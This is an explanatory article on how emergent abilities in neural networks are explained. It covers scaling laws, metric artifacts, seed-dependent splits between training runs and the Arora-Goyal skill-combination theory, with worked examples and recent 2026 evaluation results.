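# Statistical and Gradient-Based Explanations of Emergence in Neural Networks

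## What emergence means and two ways to explain it

In research on neural networks, emergence is the appearance of an ability that smaller or less trained networks lack. The standard examples come from early large language models. Models with a few billion parameters could not add three-digit numbers, but larger models of the same design could, at least some of the time. Nobody had programmed this ability in, and the models' average prediction error fell smoothly as they grew.

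Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation for such cases. Statistical explanations start from the data, or from measured regularities in how a model's error shrinks, and do not follow the network through training. Gradient-based explanations start from the equations for how the network changes at each training step and derive their consequences. Both rely on the same few ideas about how a language model learns.

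### Prediction, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values (its parameters, or weights). A language model is a network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its score is the cross-entropy loss. For a text $w_1 w_2 \dots w_t$ and a model $M$,

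$$\ell(M) = -\sum_i \log \Pr\nolimits_M[w_{i+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_i].$$

The penalty for a word is zero if the model gives the word that came next a probability of 1. The penalty is $\log 2$ at a probability of one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

No model can push the average penalty to zero, because a writer could have continued most sentences in several ways. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, build on the standard way of separating this unavoidable part from the rest. Let $p(w)$ be the probability that a human writer puts word $w$ next, and $q(w)$ the model's probability for it. Then the expected penalty splits in two:

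$$\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{q(w)} \;=\; \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{p(w)} \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the language, which training cannot reduce. The second is the excess loss, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the human ones.

Arora and Goyal illustrate the difference with an old test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Asked who feared violence, a human reader is certain it was the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that divides its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of $\log 2$, all of it excess. Because misunderstandings like this add to the excess, it matters more for abilities than the total loss does.

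Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$ lists, for each weight in the network, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Each training step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $t$ is the step number, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The weights start at random values. Training repeats this update, usually with a gradient estimated from a small batch of text, until the data or the budget runs out.

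### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how the loss on unseen text falls as models and datasets grow. The version that Arora and Goyal quote comes from Chinchilla, a language model of 2022:

$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. They read the constant 1.61 as the entropy of language and the other two terms as the excess.

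For a model with $10^{10}$ parameters and $10^{11}$ tokens, the formula gives an excess of about 0.50 and a total loss of 2.11. Multiplying both quantities by ten shrinks the size term by a factor of $10^{0.34} \approx 2.2$ and the data term by $10^{0.28} \approx 1.9$, so the excess drops to about 0.25 and the total to 1.86. The total loss falls by only 12%, but the excess, which reflects the model's mistakes, roughly halves. This is how Arora and Goyal explain why such small changes in loss go with such large changes in behavior. The halving requires growth in both quantities, since ten times the parameters with the same data would reduce the excess only to about 0.42.

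The numbers hold only for one architecture and one training recipe, and even the 1.61 depends on how the developers split text into tokens. Interpreting 1.61 as entropy also assumes that an infinitely large model with infinite data would learn the language perfectly. Nobody can check this assumption from the text alone, because a single observed word doesn't show how many others a human might have written.

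Nothing in the formula jumps. Whatever is abrupt about new abilities has to come from somewhere else.

### Which abilities count as emergent

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It traces the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still treats the 2022 paper as the reference point.

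The arithmetic example from Wei and colleagues mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about $2\cdot10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters and $10^{23}$ operations. The threshold for the same ability differed between the two model families, and Wei and colleagues state that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed. Better training data, for instance, may lower it.

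Another of their cases shows that a model's failure on a task doesn't necessarily mean larger models will fail too. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance with one worked example in the prompt, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

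Wei and colleagues also infer from their definition that one cannot predict an ability by extrapolating from small models that lack it. The definition does not establish this, because another measurement might predict the ability even when task scores stay near zero. In their own analysis of six tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving at model sizes where the task scores were still flat. Researchers dispute how much of the abruptness comes from the choice of measure. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", on the grounds that most tasks improve gradually with scale.

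A looser definition is more useful for comparing theories. An ability is emergent in this sense if it is absent at small scale or early in training and present at larger scale or later in training. The ability often rises abruptly, but this definition does not require the rise to be abrupt or unpredictable.

### Model size, data and training time

The phrase "small scale or early in training" combines several quantities that theories need to distinguish. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) use "learning curve" only for performance plotted against the amount of training data. A "training curve" plots performance against the training steps of a single run, and a "complexity curve" plots it against model size. They note that many researchers say "learning curve" when they mean the training curve.

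The graphs in Wei and colleagues' paper do not fit neatly into any of these types. Each point is a separate, finished model, and the horizontal axis is total training computation. In most of the model families they studied, computation rose roughly in proportion to parameters, while the number of training examples was often the same for every size. Chinchilla is an exception, with a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, for similar computation. They conclude that no single number captures scale, and a threshold on such a graph does not show which factor was lacking.

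Data and training time are especially easy to confuse in language models. The training text is often so large that a model passes over it only once, so every further step also brings new data. In a small experiment that cycles through a fixed dataset, training time can increase while the amount of data stays the same.

Grokking happens in that second setting. A network fits its training examples almost perfectly but fails on new ones, then begins to get the new ones right after much more training on the same examples. Researchers first described it in small networks that learn tables of modular arithmetic. The training loss is already near its minimum when the network begins to generalize, whereas in the plateaus that matter for most theories of emergence, the training loss itself has stalled. A model that sees each text once can show little grokking in the strict sense, because its losses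 on training text and unseen text stay close together.

### Two results from 2026

Recent models provide examples of both abrupt and gradual change, though neither cleanly measures the effect of scale. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes attacks on a simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

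On a graph, this would look like a vertical jump. But the test's only goal was to recover the password hash of one administrator account, so a model that got nine tenths of the way there would have scored the same as one that made no progress. The pass rate also hides large differences between two models with perfect scores, which appear on graded measures such as time and cost. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

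OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, shows the other pattern. Between March and October, the company's agents went from completing an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours to completing 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are averages over many kinds of work, and success rates in one breakdown ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. Such an average can rise steadily even if each task goes abruptly from failure to success. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) also reports the company's caution that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could explain part of the rise.

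Both comparisons are between generations of models, which differ in more than scale. OpenAI's researchers credited the GPT-6 models to new ideas in pretraining (the initial learning from text) and in the training that follows. A jump between two generations could come from any of these ideas or from size, and the results do not separate them. This is one reason theorists work so much with small networks, where they can change one quantity at a time.

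### Starting from the loss or from the training rule

Arora and Goyal leave gradient descent out because "a mechanistic explanation via mathematical analysis of gradient-based training seems difficult". They instead take the scaling law as given, and need only its general form, in which the excess loss falls as a power of model size and data. They liken this to the second law of thermodynamics, which describes bulk behavior without tracking molecules. They derive how competence must grow by combining the scaling law with a random model of which skills each text requires.

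Other statistical accounts start from how often each skill occurs in the data, how the data is connected, how results vary between training runs, or what an ideal reasoner would infer from the same examples. None of them models how the weights change during training.

This avoids a great deal of mathematics, but Arora and Goyal acknowledge that their theory cannot predict how quickly the loss falls on each kind of text, such as news, science or code. A law for the overall loss therefore cannot predict when a particular ability will appear.

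Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the opposing programme in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would derive the behavior of networks from four explicit ingredients: the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. Unlike most complex systems, a neural network has known equations of motion, and an experimenter can record every weight and gradient. They therefore see complexity, rather than hidden information, as the obstacle. Their evidence that a theory can handle this complexity includes simplified networks with exact solutions, limits in which very wide networks become tractable, and regularities that recur across architectures and datasets.

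One experiment they reproduce shows what a theory based only on the data can miss. A small network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a fixed network with three. When its output is multiplied by 0.1, its weights grow substantially and cluster around the three directions that the fixed network uses. When its output is multiplied by 30, the weights barely move, even though the loss still falls. The data and architecture are the same in both cases, so the multiplier alone determines whether the network learns new internal features. If an ability depends on such features, its timing may depend on the multiplier too.

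Gradient theory also has large gaps. Exact solutions usually require drastic simplification, such as removing every nonlinear operation from the network or choosing the starting weights to suit the task. Simon and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows why test loss follows a power law or what determines the exponents. Gradient theory therefore can't yet explain the scaling behaviour that Arora and Goyal assume.

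That makes the two approaches less like rivals. Simon and colleagues point out that physicists found the laws of Kepler and Boyle as regularities in measurements long before anyone derived them from deeper principles, and scaling laws may also be derived later. The two approaches are also useful for different problems. If the data lacks the information a task requires, no training rule can extract it, and a statistical argument is enough to show this. Only an account of training can show that gradient descent would take impractically long to find information that is present.

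Four questions make it possible to compare particular theories:

- **Whether** an ability appears at all, given the data, the network and the training budget.
- **In what order** abilities appear, and whether the order comes from the data, from dependence of one skill on another, or from the training rule.
- **How sharply** an ability appears. The answer depends on the measure and on whether it describes one run or an average over many.
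- **When** it appears. An answer has to name its axis, since a threshold in parameters, an amount of data and a number of training steps are different predictions.

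## Jumps that come from the measure or from differences between training runs

A graph that plots one score from one trained model at each size can show a jump even when models improve smoothly. The scoring rule may turn a small improvement into a large change in score, or training runs of the same size may score so differently that the graph depends on which run the researchers plotted.

### How exact-match scoring turns steady progress into a jump

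Some tasks have a ten-token answer and a grader that accepts only a perfect answer. If a model gets each token right half the time, and its errors are independent, it produces a perfect answer with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 increases that probability to about 0.11, a gain of 11 points, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 increases it to about 0.60, a gain of 49 points. If the grader counted wrong tokens instead, the average count would fall from 5 to 2 to 0.5, in proportion to the per-token error rate.

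Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned this arithmetic into a general explanation of emergent abilities. For illustration, they suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$. For an answer of $L$ tokens,

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \Big(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\Big)^{L} = e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}},$$

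where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. They acknowledge that a real model's errors are not independent from token to token, but the curves still resemble the published ones.

In this formula, a longer answer moves the curve towards larger models but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis, because multiplying the loss by $L$ has the same effect as increasing $c$. The steepness depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = -0.34$, the exponent for model size in Chinchilla's scaling law, raising accuracy from 1% to 50% takes a roughly 260-fold increase in parameters. This rise is gradual, but it can look like a jump on a graph with few points. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and his coauthors could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. At this exponent, the 26-fold gap between the last two is enough to raise accuracy from 1% to 22%.

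Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it is. A model with a true accuracy of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes a remedy called PassUntil, which generates answers to a question until one or two pass and estimates the pass rate from the number of attempts. The method only suits tasks on which random guessing never succeeds, so it does not help with multiple choice.

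### Testing the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs in two ways. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. Token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model had above-chance accuracy, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

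They also went through BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities on these tasks, over 92% appeared under either exact string match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability. This percentage describes where people had reported jumps, not how many of the jumps would disappear under another metric. They could check this for the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. Jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

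Finally, Schaeffer and his coauthors deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. A family of small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can create a jump without any abrupt change in the models, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models. The researchers explicitly say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

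### Jumps that remain under other measures

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei defended the idea he had helped define in 2022. He argued that exact match measures what people care about on many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is arbitrary and of little use. This is a fair defense of the metric, but it addresses whether the model's usefulness changes abruptly rather than whether the model itself does. Wei's other examples respond more directly to the objection that the jumps come from the metric. When models transcribe text into the phonetic alphabet, the cross-entropy loss itself bends sharply at a certain scale, and some BIG-Bench tasks jump even under metrics that give partial credit.

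Token edit distance also has a problem, which *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with the sum 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so they are equally far from 21 by edit distance, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. A model that copied the second number would get the same credit as one that nearly added correctly. Smooth progress on this measure may therefore reflect something other than progress in addition. However, the example does not show that the ability to add jumps, since a measure that respects the structure of the task would have to jump too.

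In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of up to 32 billion parameters and plotted their test scores against their pretraining loss. On MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in subjects from history to law, every model's accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The probability the models gave the correct option, which is a continuous measure, started to rise at the same loss.

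The Brier score, by contrast, was already improving before the loss reached 2.2. But a model that gives each of the four options a probability of one quarter scores

$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac14\right)^2 = 0.75,$$

while a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5 (lower is better). A model can thus halve its Brier score just by becoming less sure of its guesses. Du and colleagues found that the score was no better than 0.75 before the threshold, so the early improvement was not evidence of knowledge. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA need the same check before they count against emergence. What Du and colleagues observed is still a bend rather than a leap, since performance is flat up to a point and then rises steadily.

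In a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that continuous metrics do not make multiple-choice scores predictable. They followed individual questions through each stage of the scoring. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. After they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, and using accuracy weakened it further.

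Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probability that models give to wrong options. Suppose that a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.04, but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.05. The larger model now picks the wrong answer, even though it gives the correct one a higher probability than before. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting both probabilities.

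*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. A jump that appears only under exact match is weak evidence of an abrupt change in the model.

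### Training runs that split into two groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) accept that some jumps are real but question whether a jump marks the size at which an ability becomes learnable. Researchers usually train one model per size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's initial weights and data order).

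In their main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. The models wrote the last digit of the sum first and used markers to show which digits line up. The researchers then tested them on adding 40-digit numbers. They varied the models' size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained 200 models at each size. Attention heads are the components that let a transformer draw information from other tokens.

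At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly failed on the longer sums and one that mostly succeeded. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful cluster. As a simplified example of how this affects a scaling curve, suppose that failed runs always score 5%, successful runs always score 95%, and only the share of successful runs changes with size.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
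|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Largest | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average rises steadily, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 95%. A researcher who trains one model per size sees only one draw from each row. If the draws are independent, about 71% of graphs plotting these scores against model size would show a single clean jump from 5% to 95%. The jump would come at the second size in 15% of all graphs, at the third in 34% and at the largest in 23%. Most of the other graphs would go up and down. Two groups could therefore report sharp thresholds at different sizes for the same task. Using the same seed number at every size would not prevent this, because models of different sizes would still get unrelated starting weights, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

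The real data showed much the same pattern as the table. The most common accuracy on the addition task rose suddenly at a certain size. The average accuracy, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average accuracy among those runs all changed more gradually, with one exception between two and three layers.

At that exception, successful runs suddenly became common enough to form a cluster. At the smallest size, no run could add the longer numbers. Two well-separated groups then appeared at once when the models reached three layers, or two heads per layer in the experiment that varied width. The researchers had also considered that a single group might spread out slowly and then divide as models grew. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which the two groups appeared as the minimum capacity for the task. It is smaller than the size at which most runs succeed, so a researcher with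 a single run per size would probably put the threshold too high. Even with 200 seeds, though, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the number of runs.

Exact-match scoring could have produced the clusters by itself. If each digit's errors were independent, runs with per-digit accuracies of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 would score about 1%, 67% and 96% on 40-digit answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure. For each test sum they took the highest loss on any single token, and then averaged over the sums:

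$$\text{error}(f,X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{i} L\big(f(x_{0\dots i-1}),x_i\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ the test set and $L$ the loss on token $x_i$ given the correct tokens before it. They chose the maximum because mistakes are rare, and an average over all tokens would hide them. The two clusters remained. This answers the metric objection well, because a gap between two runs on this measure means that some token's loss differs by at least that much.

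### The same pattern in language models

Zhao and colleagues could not train hundreds of large language models, so they started instead from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

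When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most of the models scored close to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. Model size had a similar effect. On the 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored around 25% or better in every run.

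The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the test questions. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results lies from the closest distribution with a single peak, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The training loss of the same models had one smooth peak, so the split did not reflect a general division into good and bad runs.

The lowest scores in the successful group match random guessing, so the groups differ mainly in whether a model gives a valid answer at all. Some of the successful models also recovered part of their knowledge. Du and colleagues observed a different change on the same benchmark, MMLU, where models rose from 25% upwards. A graph of MMLU scores could show both changes.

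Replacing a layer also only approximates independent pretraining. All 80 models inherited the same lower layers and the features those layers had learned, so the experiment may understate how much separate runs would differ. It may also overstate the differences, because each model had little time to relearn a format after its layer was replaced. Researchers need separate pretraining runs to measure how often a model acquires an ability from scratch.

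Such runs exist for small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new pretraining runs of the Pythia language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds at each of these sizes on simple tasks such as completing a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete the string, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. The models that learned it did so at different training steps, with larger models learning it earlier on average.

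The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. For most of training, those copies are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens, so "abrupt" means within that interval. Baherwani and colleagues tested one prompt at a time because the model began to answer different prompts for the same task correctly at different steps, and an average over many prompts would have risen less sharply.

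van der Wal and colleagues present a calmer picture of the same family of models. On standard benchmarks, accuracy was largely consistent across seeds, with only two outliers among the 50 runs. Yet the seeds agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of about 0.5 by the end of training. Averaging may reconcile the two findings. If a model had an independent 50% chance of learning each of 1,000 items, its total score would vary by only about 1.6 percentage points from seed to seed, even though the outcome on every item was a coin toss. A stable benchmark average is therefore weak evidence that particular abilities appear reliably.

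Differences between seeds seem to shrink with model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. Early in training, the predictions converged sharply, then diverged. They later converged again in larger models, but never in smaller ones. If this trend continues at much larger sizes, the choice of seed matters most near the smallest scale at which a model can learn an ability. Baherwani and colleagues tested no model above 410 million parameters, and they leave open whether their results apply to larger models or harder abilities.

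### Why runs split, and what sets the odds

One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggests why so few runs end up halfway between failure and success, which a distribution of outcomes does not explain. They trained models to turn English statements into questions, using only question examples that fit both of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main clause's auxiliary. On new sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives correct English. Most six-layer models applied the correct rule every time, but some always applied the wrong one. These "failed" runs had learned a rule that also fit every question example in training.

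Average accuracy sometimes changed abruptly. It jumped from near zero to about 80% when the researchers raised the share of training sentences that favor the correct rule to 10%, so the probability of success can evidently change fast too.

The addition task has no such obvious pair of competing rules. Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for a small model's limited capacity, and that the initial weights and data order influence which ones the model learns, but they do not test this. Baherwani and colleagues trace success in their tasks to whether a model has learned the right attention patterns, which leaves open why some runs learn those patterns late or never.

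The probability of success is just as hard to derive from the outcomes. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for one artificial task, sparse parity, in which a network must say whether a small, hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset size and width, and found that a wider network could make up for having less data. In their analysis, each neuron starts with random weights, a few neurons happen to start with weights that let them find the hidden bits from relatively few examples, and a wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron.

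In the simplest version of this idea, each of $r$ neurons has an independent chance $q$ of a lucky start. The network succeeds if at least one neuron is lucky, which happens with probability $1-(1-q)^r$. For $q = 0.01$, the success rate is 10% with 10 neurons, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. Each run either succeeds or fails, but the probability of success rises smoothly with the number of neurons, much as in the addition experiment.

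This explanation is incomplete, because extra width sometimes hurts. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to count from one number to another, in sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 60. As they widened the models at a fixed depth, the average score first fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but the share of runs that succeeded dipped. If extra width only added more lottery tickets, that share should never have fallen.

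## Deriving skill combinations from scaling laws

Arora and Goyal use a scaling law for the average loss to derive a minimum level of competence at most skills and most combinations of skills. They do this by counting the ways a network's mistakes could be distributed across texts that require randomly chosen skills.

### Text-pieces, skills and cloze questions

Arora and Goyal divide the test text into text-pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding a text-piece requires skills such as grammar, logic or knowledge of the world, though the theory works without a list of them. To understand the sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators, a reader has to work out who "they" are, recognize that "because" introduces a cause, and know that demonstrations can turn violent.

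The skills and text-pieces form a bipartite graph, a network in which every link joins a text-piece to a skill needed to understand it. In the simplest version, every text-piece requires exactly $k$ skills. "Nature" picks these skills independently at random, and some unknown process turns them into text. In their lecture slides *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding*, Chen and Arora (2024) call this the mixing assumption.

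Multiple-choice cloze questions, such as "Who feared violence?", test the model's understanding of each text-piece. A second unknown process adds them at test time. The model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the text-pieces that require it, and its competence on a pair or larger tuple of skills is its success rate on the text-pieces that require all of them. A text-piece with five skills therefore counts towards five single-skill scores and ten pair scores. A wrong answer lowers all of these scores, even if weakness in only one skill caused it. This scoring understates what the model can do, but it spares Arora and Goyal from defining what combining skills involves.

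A further assumption, cloze sufficiency, connects the questions to the scaling law. Under this assumption, a model's average loss on cloze questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss in predicting the next word. Let $\delta$ be the average cloze loss per text-piece, and count a text-piece as wrong if its loss is at least 1/2. Then at most a fraction $\theta = 2\delta$ of the text-pieces are wrong, since otherwise the average loss would exceed $\delta$.

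### Bounding the error on most skills

A model that gets 10% of text-pieces wrong may fail much more often on some skills than on others. Its mistakes could cluster on texts that require irony, for instance. When all skills are equally common, the average failure rate over skills is 10%, but that average is compatible with a 50% failure rate on a fifth of the skills and no failures on the rest. Arora and Goyal reject reasoning from averages because nobody knows how a trained model's mistakes relate to the skill graph.

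Their solution is to allow the mistakes to fall on any set of text-pieces at all. They show that in almost every random graph, no set of a given size can do serious damage to many skills at once. With $N_1$ text-pieces and a much smaller number of skills, the argument has three steps:

1. There are about $2^{N_1 H(\theta)}$ ways to choose which fraction $\theta$ of the text-pieces are wrong. Here $H(\theta) = -\theta\log_2\theta-(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$ is the binary entropy.
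2. Take one such error set, and any group that contains a fraction $\alpha$ of the skills. The error set has $k\theta N_1$ links, and each leads to the group with probability $\alpha$. For the group's error rate to be $\beta$ times the average, a fraction $\beta\alpha$ of the links must lead there. The probability of this is about $2^{-k\theta N_1 \mathrm{KL}(\beta\alpha\|\alpha)}$, where $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ measures how far the fraction $p$ is from the expected $q$.
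3. Multiplying the number of error sets by this probability gives the expected number of harmful ones. The number of possible skill groups is too small to matter. If the probability shrinks faster than the number of sets grows, the expected number goes to zero, and a random graph almost certainly contains no harmful set.

The result is their Theorem 8. Arora and Goyal print the condition in a longer form, which simplifies to

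$$k\,\theta\;\mathrm{KL}(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha) \;>\; H(\theta), \qquad \beta>1,\quad \alpha\beta<1.$$

Whenever this holds, at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the skills have an error rate of at most $\beta\theta$, no matter which text-pieces the model gets wrong. Here $k$ is the number of skills per text-piece, $\theta$ is the fraction of text-pieces the model gets wrong, $\alpha$ is the fraction of skills left without a guarantee, and $\beta$ is the ratio of the guaranteed maximum error rate to the average.

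For $\theta = 0.1$, the entropy $H(\theta)$ is 0.469 bits, so the KL term must exceed $4.69/k$ bits. Setting $\alpha = 0.2$ gives a guarantee for 80% of the skills:

| Skills per text-piece ($k$) | KL needed (bits) | Smallest $\beta\alpha$ that works | Error on at least 80% of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.35 | none | no useful bound |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.79 | at most 40% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.61 | at most 31% |
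| 16 | 0.29 | 0.49 | at most 24% |

With two skills per text-piece, the condition requires the KL term to reach 2.35 bits, but its maximum is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$. The theorem therefore adds nothing to simple averaging, which already shows that at most a fifth of the skills can have error rates of 50% or more.

More skills per text-piece give a better guarantee because mistakes are harder to concentrate in a small group of skills. A text-piece with 16 skills will rarely draw most of them from one weak fifth of all skills, so each mistake also counts against many skills outside that fifth. The theorem's bound is looser than it needs to be. With $k=2$, about 4% of text-pieces take both skills from a given fifth, and 32% take exactly one. The worst error set would contain that 4% and another 6% with one skill from the group. The group's error rate would then be $0.14/0.40 = 35\%$. The same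 count for $k=8$ gives 23%, while the theorem gives 31%.

Arora and Goyal infer that complex text should be better training material. A college textbook presumably uses more skills per passage than a primary school book, so the same loss on it would guarantee greater competence. Complex text would only have this advantage if loss fell equally fast on both kinds of text, and they know of no scaling study that separates texts by quality.

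### From single skills to combinations

The same theorem covers pairs of skills. Suppose a larger model has half the loss of an earlier one, and we join its test text-pieces at random, two at a time. A joined text counts as wrong if either half is wrong, which doubles the error fraction and brings it back to the earlier model's $\theta$. Each joined text has $2k$ random skills, or $k$ random pairs of skills. Every number in the theorem stays the same when pairs replace skills, so the larger model has the guarantee for pairs that the earlier model had for single skills. In general, dividing the loss by $k'$ gives the same guarantee for tuples of $k'$ skills, which is Arora and Goyal's Corollary 13.

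For example, if a model gets 5% of text-pieces wrong and each text-piece involves eight skills, its error rate is at most 16% on at least 80% of skills. Its error rate is at most 31% on at least 80% of skill pairs, and at most 56% on at least 80% of four-skill combinations.

Under Chinchilla's law, each tenfold increase in parameters and data roughly halves the excess loss, which doubles the size of the skill tuples that have a given guarantee. *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, a short talk (Arora, 2023), presented this doubling as the theory's main result. The tuples cannot grow beyond $k$ skills, because no text-piece shows more than $k$ skills together.

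In this derivation, the upper bound on the error rate for tuples of any given size falls smoothly as the loss falls, which fits Arora and Goyal's term "slow emergence". Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, also note that the theory has no phase transition. Their paper and Liao and Chang's *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) present related graph models that do have a true threshold.

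### Slingshot generalization

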